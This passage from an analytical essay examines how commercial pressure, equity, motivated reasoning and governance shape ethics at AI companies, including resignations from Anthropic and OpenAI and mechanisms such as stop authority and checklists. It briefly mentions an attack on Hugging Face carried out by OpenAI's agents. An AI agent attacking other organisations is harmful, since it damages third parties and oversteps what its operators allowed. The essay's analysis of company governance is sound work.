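- Commercial goals push ethical concerns aside.
- Many departments share responsibility, so nobody is clearly accountable.
- The company displays its ethical commitments in public but gives them little authority inside.

All five have parallels in the cases above, such as the lack of time Robinson described. The idea is close to decoupling but puts more emphasis on change. A company might sincerely set up an ethics review that works well for years, then lose the benefit when a rival appears and everyone starts to hurry. Frimpong distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible.

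The study cannot establish that competition causes ethics suppression. Frimpong relied on public documents, coded them alone and acknowledges that they do not reveal internal decisions or intentions. All four companies faced strong competition and had known controversies, so there was no calmer company to compare them with. Frimpong also found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, yet still took this as a sign that mature companies are at risk. It is hard to see what would count against the theory if both open conflict and its absence support it.

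A stronger study would follow the same reviewers over time. For example, a company could compare the share of their recommended delays that it adopted in the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If that share fell sharply while the recommendations stayed similar, competition would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Why public cases mislead

An objection usually becomes public because the people involved failed to settle it. Suppose that staff at one company raise 100 serious objections in a year, and managers accept 70 of them. The press reports six of the rejected objections and one of the accepted ones. Someone who followed the news would think that managers had rejected six out of seven objections, or 86%, when they had rejected 30%.

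Quiet compromises leave little trace, and even formal interventions can stay hidden for a long time. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays, which outsiders know about because he described them in court.

The public record can also make companies look better than they are. Companies have good reason to announce when they were careful, as OpenAI did in August 2026. People who lost an argument may say nothing because they need a reference or have signed restrictive exit agreements, such as those OpenAI used until 2024. So we can't correct the record simply by assuming that companies behave better than it suggests.

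Both sides also have an interest in how these disputes are described. Robinson acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, although he said the decision to speak was his alone. OpenAI has customers and regulators to reassure. Documents from the time of a dispute are more reliable than later statements, which makes the note about Facebook's score and the recording of Microsoft's meeting especially valuable. But people who leak documents choose which ones to leak, and Zuckerberg complained that journalists were using the documents Haugen leaked selectively.

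These cases are mostly about people who acted on their values, so they are a poor guide to those who did not. The Maven letter's 4,000 signatures were an unusually large number for a technology company, but Alphabet had more than 80,000 employees at the time, and about 95% of them did not sign. Some supported the contract, others may have feared for their jobs, and many had probably never thought about it.

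## Resignations, equity and the belief that building AI is the ethical choice

The engineer with the hiring tool has to choose between her team's launch date and her sense of fairness. Staff at a frontier lab with a safety mission may feel no such conflict. If they believe the world is safer with their company in the lead, releasing a better model, winning customers and raising the company's value can all seem right. They think they are acting on their values, though an outsider might assume that money has crowded those values out.

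### The argument for staying ahead

Anthropic is the clearest example of the belief that building AI is the ethical choice. Dario Amodei and its other founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, defends its rapid progress as a "race to the top", according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects other companies to eventually adopt a leading developer's advances in safety.

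Motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they want to be true, could affect every step of the wider argument for working at such a company.

| Step | How motivated reasoning could enter |
|---|---|
| Somebody will soon build extremely powerful AI, whatever we do | Staff may overlook how much their own work speeds up the race |
| The outcome will be better if the most careful developer is ahead | They may overestimate how long a lead will last |
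| We are more careful than our competitors | They may judge competitors by their worst conduct and themselves by their intentions |
| Staying ahead takes the best models, and the revenue to pay for them | They may come to see almost any commercial decision as a safety measure |
| So building and selling powerful AI is the responsible choice | The conclusion lets them keep well-paid work that they enjoy |

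A well-informed person could sincerely accept all of this, but a small bias at each step can change the conclusion. Suppose an employee thinks each of the first four steps is 80% likely to be true, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If wishful thinking raises each figure to 90%, the chance rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the employee now thinks the argument is more likely right than wrong.

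The second step depends on what a company can do with a lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If a competitor is three weeks behind, a company that pauses for three months will be behind for about the last ten weeks of the pause. CA23 also lists benefits that do not require a long lead. Commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

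The third step can be true of only one company at a time. If most staff at each of three labs think their own is the most careful, most staff at at least two of the labs are wrong. Safety records may not show which lab is the most careful, because serious incidents are rare. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

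A company can also be more careful than its competitors and still not careful enough. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but "still inadequate". *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But it argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, we can judge a lab's sincerity partly by how hard it works to end the race to build AI.

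### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

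Coxon objected to Anthropic's strategy and where it might lead. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. Coxon expected that it eventually would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. He said he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had had little time to observe how it made decisions.

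Two senior colleagues supported much of what he said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

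Ethical fading cannot explain why Hubinger and Marks stayed, because both described the danger publicly and plainly. Moral disengagement could explain it, since people who expect to make things safer can use that to justify staying. Another possible explanation is that they judged, sincerely and correctly, that they do more good inside. Of Marks's two reasons, fear of a worse competitor is part of the mission argument, but commercial pressure would also affect a company with no mission.

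Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that he and Coxon agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had said a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Amodei had just published an essay in favour of "pacing" AI development, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. According to So8res, Amodei also told CNN that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and Coxon almost immediately rejected that description.

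### What Zarkesh noticed after leaving

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. About three months later, on 26 November 2026, he published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). It gives an unusually direct account of how the mission argument can affect someone who believes it.

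Zarkesh still thinks that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he sees these good intentions as the start of the problem. If employees think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromising on safety. He gradually became disturbed by how strong a case anyone needed to make for a decision that might cause the company to fall behind.

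He says Anthropic's strategy changed in stages. At first, the company was unsure whether to make models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without making it advance faster, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, as desirable. He also says Anthropic removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, which he attributes to competitive pressure.

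Zarkesh thinks this gives the company a reason to keep a low opinion of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to justify its own speed on safety grounds. He noticed the same thing in himself. As competitors came to share Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that work he was proud of had done harm. He did not realise how motivated his own reasoning had been until he left, and thinks such reasoning is hard to spot among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues with the same biases.

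This account does not require any of the usual incentives. If an employee's self-respect already depends on the company being good for the world, nobody has to threaten their bonus. Paying altruistic staff less for launches might therefore change little, and hiring more such staff could make the problem worse.

Someone who has given up a good job also has a reason to believe that the job was harmful. IT之家 reports that talking with hundreds of people since he left has made Zarkesh more certain that he was right to go. The changes in strategy also have an innocent explanation, since dropping a promise to pause alone may be sensible if competitors would overtake the company.

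A fairer test of a company's motives is whether it takes actions that risk its lead. Anthropic's record on this test is mixed. Zarkesh credits it with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large pretraining run, moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

### The departures of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. In a letter to colleagues, he listed work he was proud of, including bioterrorism defences that Anthropic had put into use. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that people at the company constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", but he gave no example. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter for expressing deep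 concern about "something".

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week, after the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained in The New York Times that she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. But people tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising revenue would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what they disclose.

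The researchers who left that week gave reasons that had little in common, although Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, and other reporters presented the departures as one story about researchers who quit over risk. Hitzig cited a business decision and the incentive she expected it to create, so her resignation is good evidence that an employee saw a conflict between revenue and ethics. It is weaker evidence that the harm followed, because the advertisements had only just appeared. Sharma's letter supports the claim that he felt pressure, but it is an inference that Anthropic had overruled him on safety. He may have left mainly because he wanted a different life.

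### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, asked staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) admits to his own motivated reasoning. For years he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

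Bengio argues that safety teams do not slow the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with a lab's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who stayed in their jobs out of "almost resignation" because they believed the race would happen anyway and they could only make their own part of it as safe as possible. If thousands of people share that belief, they may help make it come true.

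Bengio has an interest in the answer, though probably not a financial one. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to hire the people he is addressing. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a foundation that funds work on AI risk after about seven years to join Anthropic, and explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Those who stay can also see problems that outsiders would never hear about. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response.

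The strongest reason to stay is that Bengio's call would remove the people whose replacements are likely to care less than they do. Suppose ten people advise on releases at a lab, and six of them would recommend delaying a risky model. If three of the six resign and the company replaces them with people who favour launching, a six-to-four majority for delay becomes a seven-to-three majority against it.

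The effect of a resignation depends heavily on the job. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon makes models more capable, so the lab may slow down a little when that person leaves. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab may launch just as quickly with fewer checks. Benton avoided part of this trade-off by arranging to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Someone there can still use what they learned at a lab, but has to rely on labs for access to their systems.

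Records of disputed decisions would help settle whether safety-minded staff should stay or leave. For each decision, a researcher would need to know what those staff recommended, what the company did, and what it would probably have done without them. Teams that lost a safety-minded member for an unrelated reason, such as a family move, would make a useful comparison. If these teams then released models with less testing, that would favour staying, whereas if the only change was a delay to the next model, that would favour leaving.

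Public events are much harder to interpret. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run after Coxon resigned, but also after the Hugging Face attack, the July letter and months of work by the people who had stayed, so both those who leave and those who stay can claim credit for the delay.

### What shares do to the price of dissent

An engineer who leaves a frontier lab can forfeit unvested shares worth far more than her salary. Suppose she receives a $1 million grant that vests evenly over four years, so that $750,000 is unvested after one year. If the company's value then triples, she would give up $2.25 million by leaving. If she thinks a public objection carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss from objecting rises from $37,500 to $112,500, even though her job and values are the same.

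Vested shares also matter more at a frontier lab than at a large software firm, because the lab may depend on a few models. If a long safety pause cut the company's value by a tenth, an employee with $5 million in vested shares would lose $500,000. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

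Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only during a tender offer, when the company lets investors buy them. An employee may therefore be a millionaire on paper and still be unable to afford a year without work. Going public should make it easier for employees to sell their vested shares and then speak freely, but they still could not sell unvested shares.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, since employees must stay six months first. As he told Mills, he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which makes his warning more credible. He still owned OpenAI shares and could in principle have benefited from damage to a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

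Anthropic tries to find out what applicants would do if safety and money conflicted. In August, Mills reported in Axios that one applicant was asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Amodei had reportedly questioned whether newer staff were joining for the right reasons. The interview question may put off a few people who care only about pay, but it tests only what applicants say before they own any shares, and it is easy to prepare for. Some applicants spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching.

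Some staff promise their wealth to charity. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* had made a legally binding pledge to give away half of their shares and expected to donate most of the rest, but had not yet been able to sell any. Amodei has pledged 80% of his wealth. A pledge weakens an employee's selfish reason to want a high valuation but adds an altruistic one. An employee who plans to spend $3 million on malaria nets may feel that a safety pause would lead to more deaths from malaria, and that feeling is harder to recognise as a bias than greed is.

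### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who leave a company can usually keep their vested shares and speak freely within the limits of confidentiality. OpenAI's terms were much stricter until 2024. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity.

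Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. Someone in his position could lose far more money by making a single critical remark after leaving than by resigning.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity. He may have signed them without reading the details. OpenAI removed the provision, told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where that promise was mutual.

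Even if OpenAI never enforced the terms, a former employee with most of their savings at risk had good reason to stay silent. The company could also decide who took part in tender offers, so people might worry about being unable to sell equity they still owned. We therefore cannot treat the silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 as a sign that they approved of its conduct.

### The staff letter of November 2023

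OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within a week.

At the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

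Employees who admired Altman had reason to sign the letter, as did those who thought the board was about to wreck the company best placed to develop AI well. Their signatures therefore don't show that staff chose money over the board's duty to keep AI safe. The signatories accused the directors of undermining the mission and complained that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". The board believed the mission could require OpenAI to fail, but many staff had come to find the mission hard to distinguish from the company's survival.

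Signing also took little courage. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, and refusing became more awkward as more colleagues signed. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressured by colleagues to sign.

Money from the sale cannot explain every signature if, for example, 200 of the 770 employees had joined too recently to sell anything. At most 70 people did not sign, so at least 130 of those 200 would have signed without expecting money from the sale. They could still have been protecting unvested equity, which would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed.

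So few people refused to sign that there is almost nobody to compare the signatories with. Even comparing staff with large and small holdings would be hard to interpret, because those with the most equity had often worked with Altman the longest and may have trusted him more. Private messages from that weekend might show what people were worried about. A guarantee from the investors to buy the shares whoever ran OpenAI would have been more informative, because anyone who still signed would have had one less financial reason to sign.

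## Mechanisms inside the company

A guaranteed share sale is an unusual way to protect employees' judgement from financial pressure. Companies can also take more ordinary steps, such as changing who approves a release, what counts towards promotion, how much time a team has for testing and how staff raise a problem. These steps address different causes, so a change that helps one team may not help another.

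### Stop authority outside the product team

Everyone who could have delayed the hiring tool had a reason not to. A company can instead give the power to stop a launch to a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on it. The reviewer also needs a boss outside the product team. Otherwise, a manager who missed a goal because of the reviewer's decision could retaliate in the next performance review.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an arrangement like this for NASA. An independent engineering authority would control technical requirements and every exception to them, with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedule or cost. A similar reviewer at the hiring company would control the two-point limit on the gap between men's and women's scores, so the team could no longer grant itself an exception.

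Scientists who work with people's data already often need outside approval. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency. Three of them said that approval from the agency's human research ethics committee was important for settling how they could use sensitive data. But a committee that approves the use of data at the start of a project may never see the finished product.

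*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies. One recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". This is one person's memory, but it describes a change in what a company released. Accessibility is easier to enforce than fairness, though, because published standards give teams a definite test to pass.

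Frontier labs tend to leave the final decision on releases to their leaders. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave it to the chief executive. Anthropic's scaling policy of May 2025, quoted in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), gave it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would probably ask for internal and external feedback first. Both policies tied releases to safety, but neither separated the decision from commercial goals, because a chief executive is also responsible for revenue.

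Reviewers can stop a flawed product only if they notice the flaw. Suppose a company launches 100 products a year, and ten have a serious flaw. Its reviewers examine 40 of the launches and notice three-quarters of the flaws in them, so they find about three of the ten. If product teams take their advice half the time, the company fixes 1.5 flawed products a year on average. If the reviewers could block launches, it would fix all three. It would also fix three if the reviewers could still only advise but examined 80 launches.

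Authority to stop a release can also make reviewers too cautious. If a company blames them for every harmful release but never for a needless delay, they will hold back good products, and executives will look for ways to bypass the reviewers. A written limit on that authority and a quick appeal to someone outside the product team would help.

Akbar, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and surveyed practitioners for *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development*, which ranks the things that encourage ethical development. Governance bodies and leaders with responsibility for ethics came near the top. The ranking is good evidence that people in the field like these ideas, but it cannot show that companies with such bodies release safer products.

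### Promotion credit and performance targets

In the multitask model, an engineer stops checking for harm when the reward for shipping gets too high. A company could respond by rewarding checking as well. If g is the reward for each unit of checking, the engineer now maximises:

b·s + (v + g)·c − ½(s² + c²) − k·s·c

Solving this as before gives:

c = (v + g − k·b) / (1 − k²)

With v = 1, k = 0.5 and b = 2, she does no checking unless she is rewarded for it. Setting g = 0.5 raises her checking to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67. The company could get the same checking by halving the reward for shipping, but it would lose much more shipping effort.

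| Rewards | Shipping effort (s) | Checking effort (c) |
|---|---|---|
| High reward for shipping only (b = 2, g = 0) | 2 | 0 |
| The same, plus a reward for checking (b = 2, g = 0.5) | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Half the reward for shipping (b = 1, g = 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

This makes a little promotion credit for safety work seem likely to produce a lot of checking, but only if the company can measure checking. Suppose it can count fairness reports but can't tell whether anyone ran careful tests before writing them. The reward then encourages engineers to write reports, but it drops out of the equation for c, and checking goes back to zero.

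Reports can even displace checking that engineers would have done anyway. In the last row of the table, the engineer puts 0.67 into shipping and 0.67 into checking, although she gets no reward for checking. If she also has to spend a fixed effort of 0.5 on reports, and reports compete with both tasks as much as the tasks compete with each other, both figures fall to 0.5. Some companies already create this risk by counting good documentation towards employees' performance targets. A company could reduce it by rerunning a random sample of the tests, so that some of the reward depends on real checking.

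Motivation crowding could also undermine the scheme. If the reward made the engineer care less about checking for its own sake, and v fell from 1 to 0.6, her checking would reach only 0.13.

The practitioners who met Madaio and colleagues wanted performance targets but also distrusted them. One product manager found it hard to justify fairness work because it would not improve any of the main metrics the company used to judge the team. Another suggested that a vice-president review a quarterly list rating each product manager green, yellow or red on fairness. But a third participant warned that the usual rewards already encourage product managers to "look like they've done the right thing". If bonuses depended on a green rating, managers would have a reason to choose easy tests.

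Microsoft has tied pay to a related goal, cybersecurity. After hackers linked to China and Russia broke into its systems, the company announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. It later added security to every employee's performance review. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to cut his cash bonus for that year, and received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. But his total pay rose to about $79 million, most of it in shares, so his financial interest in the share price was far larger than the cut.

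Fairness would be harder to reward than security. Attackers eventually expose many security flaws, which gives a company some way to check whether its staff earned their bonuses. But job applicants seldom learn that a hiring tool wrongly rejected them.

### Protected time and staff

Companies under deadline pressure treat fairness as optional or leave it until they have time, according to earlier research reviewed in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025). A participant in the checklist workshops said that even in a room full of people who care, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes".

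Protected time would make testing part of the schedule. The hiring team found the flaw nine days before the release on 24 September, and the fix took three weeks. If the team had been required to finish its fairness tests by 3 September, it would have had time to make the same fix before the release. The engineer would not have had to ask for a delay, and the product manager would still have met the quarterly goal.

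Experimental evidence from outside software companies suggests that being in a hurry affects whether people act on their values. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Some were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan, but the subject of the talk made no significant difference. The sample was small and helping took only a few minutes, but the experiment varied only the students' hurry and the subject of their talk.

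Time set aside for ethics is easy to lose. If a team reserves three weeks for fairness problems and an ordinary feature runs late, it will be tempted to use those weeks to finish the feature. The time would be better protected if the product manager needed permission from outside the team to use it for anything else. Larger promises can be broken too. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received far less computing power than the company had pledged.

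Without dedicated staff, people do the work on top of their own jobs. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023) describes how practitioners at 17 companies coped with a lack of resources and incentives by attaching fairness work to existing requirements, such as privacy reviews. This is clever because a privacy review is already scheduled. But a privacy reviewer might approve the hiring tool after confirming that it stores applicants' data securely, without comparing its scores for men and women.

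### Checklists that practitioners helped to design

A checklist could help a team that forgets to look for ethical problems or leaves the job to one concerned engineer. Madaio and colleagues designed theirs with the people who would use it, because pilots and surgeons had misused or ignored checklists that others imposed on them. Practitioners suggested changes in two rounds of workshops, and the researchers revised the checklist after each.

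The result covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to monitoring after release. It sets no pass marks, because practitioners feared that fixed thresholds would be easy to game. Teams have to define their own fairness criteria and look for possible harms to different groups. At the first stage, the hiring team would list the groups its tool might affect. Someone might think of mothers at that point, months before the launch, when the work-history feature would be easy to remove.

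Without pass marks, a team can also set its own criteria nine days before a launch and choose ones that its product already meets. It would be safer to fix the criteria at the design stage and require outside approval to change them.

Surgical checklists have had varying results. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced one. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The death rate there fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant. Neither study assigned checklists at random, and the hospitals differed in many ways. But a hospital that must report its checklist use has a reason to tick the boxes whether or not its surgeons pay attention.

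Nobody has yet shown that the AI fairness checklist changes products. In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt it to their own work. Only three had used it before. Several thought that discussing which items to keep would make colleagues more aware of possible harms, which a team would need if ethical fading were the problem.

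The follow-up also showed that a general checklist leaves much of the work to its users. One item has teams consider who gains or loses power because of a system. A participant who loved the question expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Somebody then has to turn the question into tasks, prioritise them and assign them. Madaio and colleagues found that employers rarely recognise this as work.

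Under the checklist, teams should consider abandoning a product if they can't reduce its harms, but participants didn't know who could make that decision. One product manager wanted a trained adviser to review each completed checklist, and asked whether a senior manager or an expert in fairness should make the final "go" or "no-go" decision. Most participants thought nobody in their organisation had enough expertise to approve the work. If nobody has the authority to stop a release, the hiring team could complete every item, record the harm to mothers and release the tool anyway.

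Another participant said the checklist was for people "engaging in good faith" and that he had no way to make a company do so. Both studies came largely from Microsoft Research, and the researchers were studying their own checklist, but they reported these doubts at length.

### RESOLVEDD, an ethics method that students had to use

In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) tested whether forcing an ethics method on people who don't want it achieves anything. Five teams of students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland spent ten weeks designing futuristic products, and their course required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics.

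Someone using RESOLVEDD reviews the facts, identifies the ethical problem and lists possible solutions. They then predict each solution's outcomes, its effects on people and the values it would uphold or violate. Finally, they evaluate the solutions, choose one and defend it against objections. For the hiring team, the solutions might include launching as planned, switching off the work-history feature and delaying the launch by three weeks. In the last step, the product manager would have to write down why mothers should lose out for the sake of an on-time launch.

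The students disliked the nine-step method. They cared more about finishing on time, making a workable product and competing with the other teams. One team called the method a burden, and another felt "there was nothing to gain from it". The students did most of their ethical thinking in ordinary group discussions, which they later rewrote to fit the nine steps.

Yet Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that the requirement increased the students' sense of responsibility. Talking about ethics became socially acceptable in the teams, and members discussed matters such as misuse and the loss of jobs. One team decided that its product would recognise its registered owner biometrically so that nobody else could use it. The method also left a written record of each decision and the reasons for it, but it did not make anyone accountable. Some teams passed that responsibility to users or said their product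 was only a prototype.

The evidence that compulsion made the students more responsible is weak because the study had no comparison group and the researchers interviewed the teams only after the course. Students who have just spent ten weeks on compulsory ethics exercises will naturally have more to say about responsibility. Vakkuri and Kemell also leave open whether any other ethical method would have had the same effect.

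An earlier paper on the same five teams, *Ethically Aligned Design* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), distinguishes between commitment out of belief and commitment out of obligation. The students felt obliged, and the researchers expected their commitment to disappear when the pressure did. That is plausible, since no team developed its own reasons to keep using the method, but nobody followed the students into later projects to check. Companies may therefore do better to keep the requirement in place than to wait for employees to believe in it.

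### Codes, training and company values

Ethics codes are easy to adopt, and they were widespread among large American companies by the 1990s, although companies differed greatly in how far they put their codes into practice. A code could help an engineer who doesn't know what her employer expects, but in the experiment with the ACM code, reading it made no significant difference to developers' decisions. Training is more useful when engineers lack knowledge, but it doesn't help an engineer who already knows what to do and needs three more weeks to do it.

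The values employees see in practice may influence them more than a written code. Maile and colleagues interviewed 30 employees of five technology businesses in the UK in 2021 and 2022, including 13 in engineering. Most knew their company's values well and said these came up in everyday conversation. They learned the values from colleagues who set a good example, and from people whose selfish behaviour others criticised in the corridor.

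Three conditions seemed to matter. Employees had to see colleagues living by the values and believe in them personally, and the values had to describe the company truthfully. A recent graduate dismissed their employer's values as "corporate garb" with little behind it. Maile and colleagues suggest including values in performance appraisals, which would make living by them part of the job.

The companies shared the values of teamwork, challenging the status quo and putting the customer first. Challenging the status quo would encourage the hiring engineer to object, but teamwork might make her reluctant to spoil a launch for which colleagues had worked weekends. Putting the customer first would favour the employer who buys the tool over the applicants, so a company can practise its values sincerely and still neglect the people its product harms.

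Many interviewees also said that their values already matched the company's, and some thought that people whose values differed would leave. The companies may therefore have attracted and kept people who shared their values rather than changed people's values, although other interviewees felt that working there had changed them. Few described a serious conflict between a company value and a commercial goal, and one had never had to refuse an order as wrong. The companies also helped choose who took part. The study is good evidence that employees can find company values meaningful, but not that those values would still guide decisions after a missed quarterly goal.

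### Shared decisions in German start-ups

Shared decision-making would give employees some of the power that engineers often say they lack. It has a long history in Germany, where co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*) gives workers a legal role in running companies. Employees in all but the smallest workplaces can elect a works council, and in companies with more than 500 employees they generally also elect a third or half of the supervisory board.

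*German AI Start-Ups and "AI Ethics"* (Sloane and Zakrzewski, 2022) draws on 64 interviews about what ethics meant to people in the industry. Sloane and Zakrzewski identified ten principles and described co-determination and responsibility as the most prominent. They argue that new ethical practices last longer when they fit a workplace's existing culture. A vote on whether to accept a controversial customer might therefore seem normal at a German start-up but strange at a company where the founder decides everything.

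At the hiring company, the staff could vote on whether to delay the launch. A vote, especially a secret one, would help if most of them agreed with the engineer but were afraid to say so. But it would leave out the applicants, and employees share many of the company's incentives. When more than 700 people at OpenAI signed the letter demanding Altman's return, they had a great deal of power and used it against the board whose job was to protect the mission.

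Almost two-thirds of the interviewees were founders or co-founders, who may remember their companies as more democratic than their employees would. Sloane and Zakrzewski studied what people meant by ethics and how they organised it, not whether shared decisions led to safer products. German law also focuses on employees' interests, such as working hours and workplace monitoring, so a works council would not normally have the right to stop an unfair product.

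### Routine ways to raise a concern

An engineer who interrupts a launch to raise an ethical problem draws attention to herself. One participant in the checklist study said the process had no set point for anyone to speak up, so objecting meant being an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another had heard senior staff tell a room of junior designers to do the right thing without worrying about their careers, but that advice is hard to act on.

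A routine channel makes raising concerns part of everyone's job. Before each release, the company could ask every member of the hiring team to name the most serious remaining problem and who it might harm. A named person outside the team would have to reply in writing within, say, two working days. An engineer who raised a concern would be answering a question everyone had been asked, and the company could not claim it hadn't known.

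Some practitioners compared this to a "big red button" in software security, which would let anyone stop a release without being seen as a troublemaker. Evidence from hospitals is encouraging. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen. But feeling able to speak up is only part of the problem, since OpenAI kept to its schedule even after the two employees warned about monitoring.

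A channel for raising concerns can make matters worse if managers ignore it, because engineers who get no reply learn that objecting is useless. It can also collect so many trivial complaints that reviewers miss the serious ones. A company could tell its staff how many concerns led to a change and why it rejected the others. Those figures and reasons would be hard to fake if the people who raised the concerns could see them.

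### The business case for ethics

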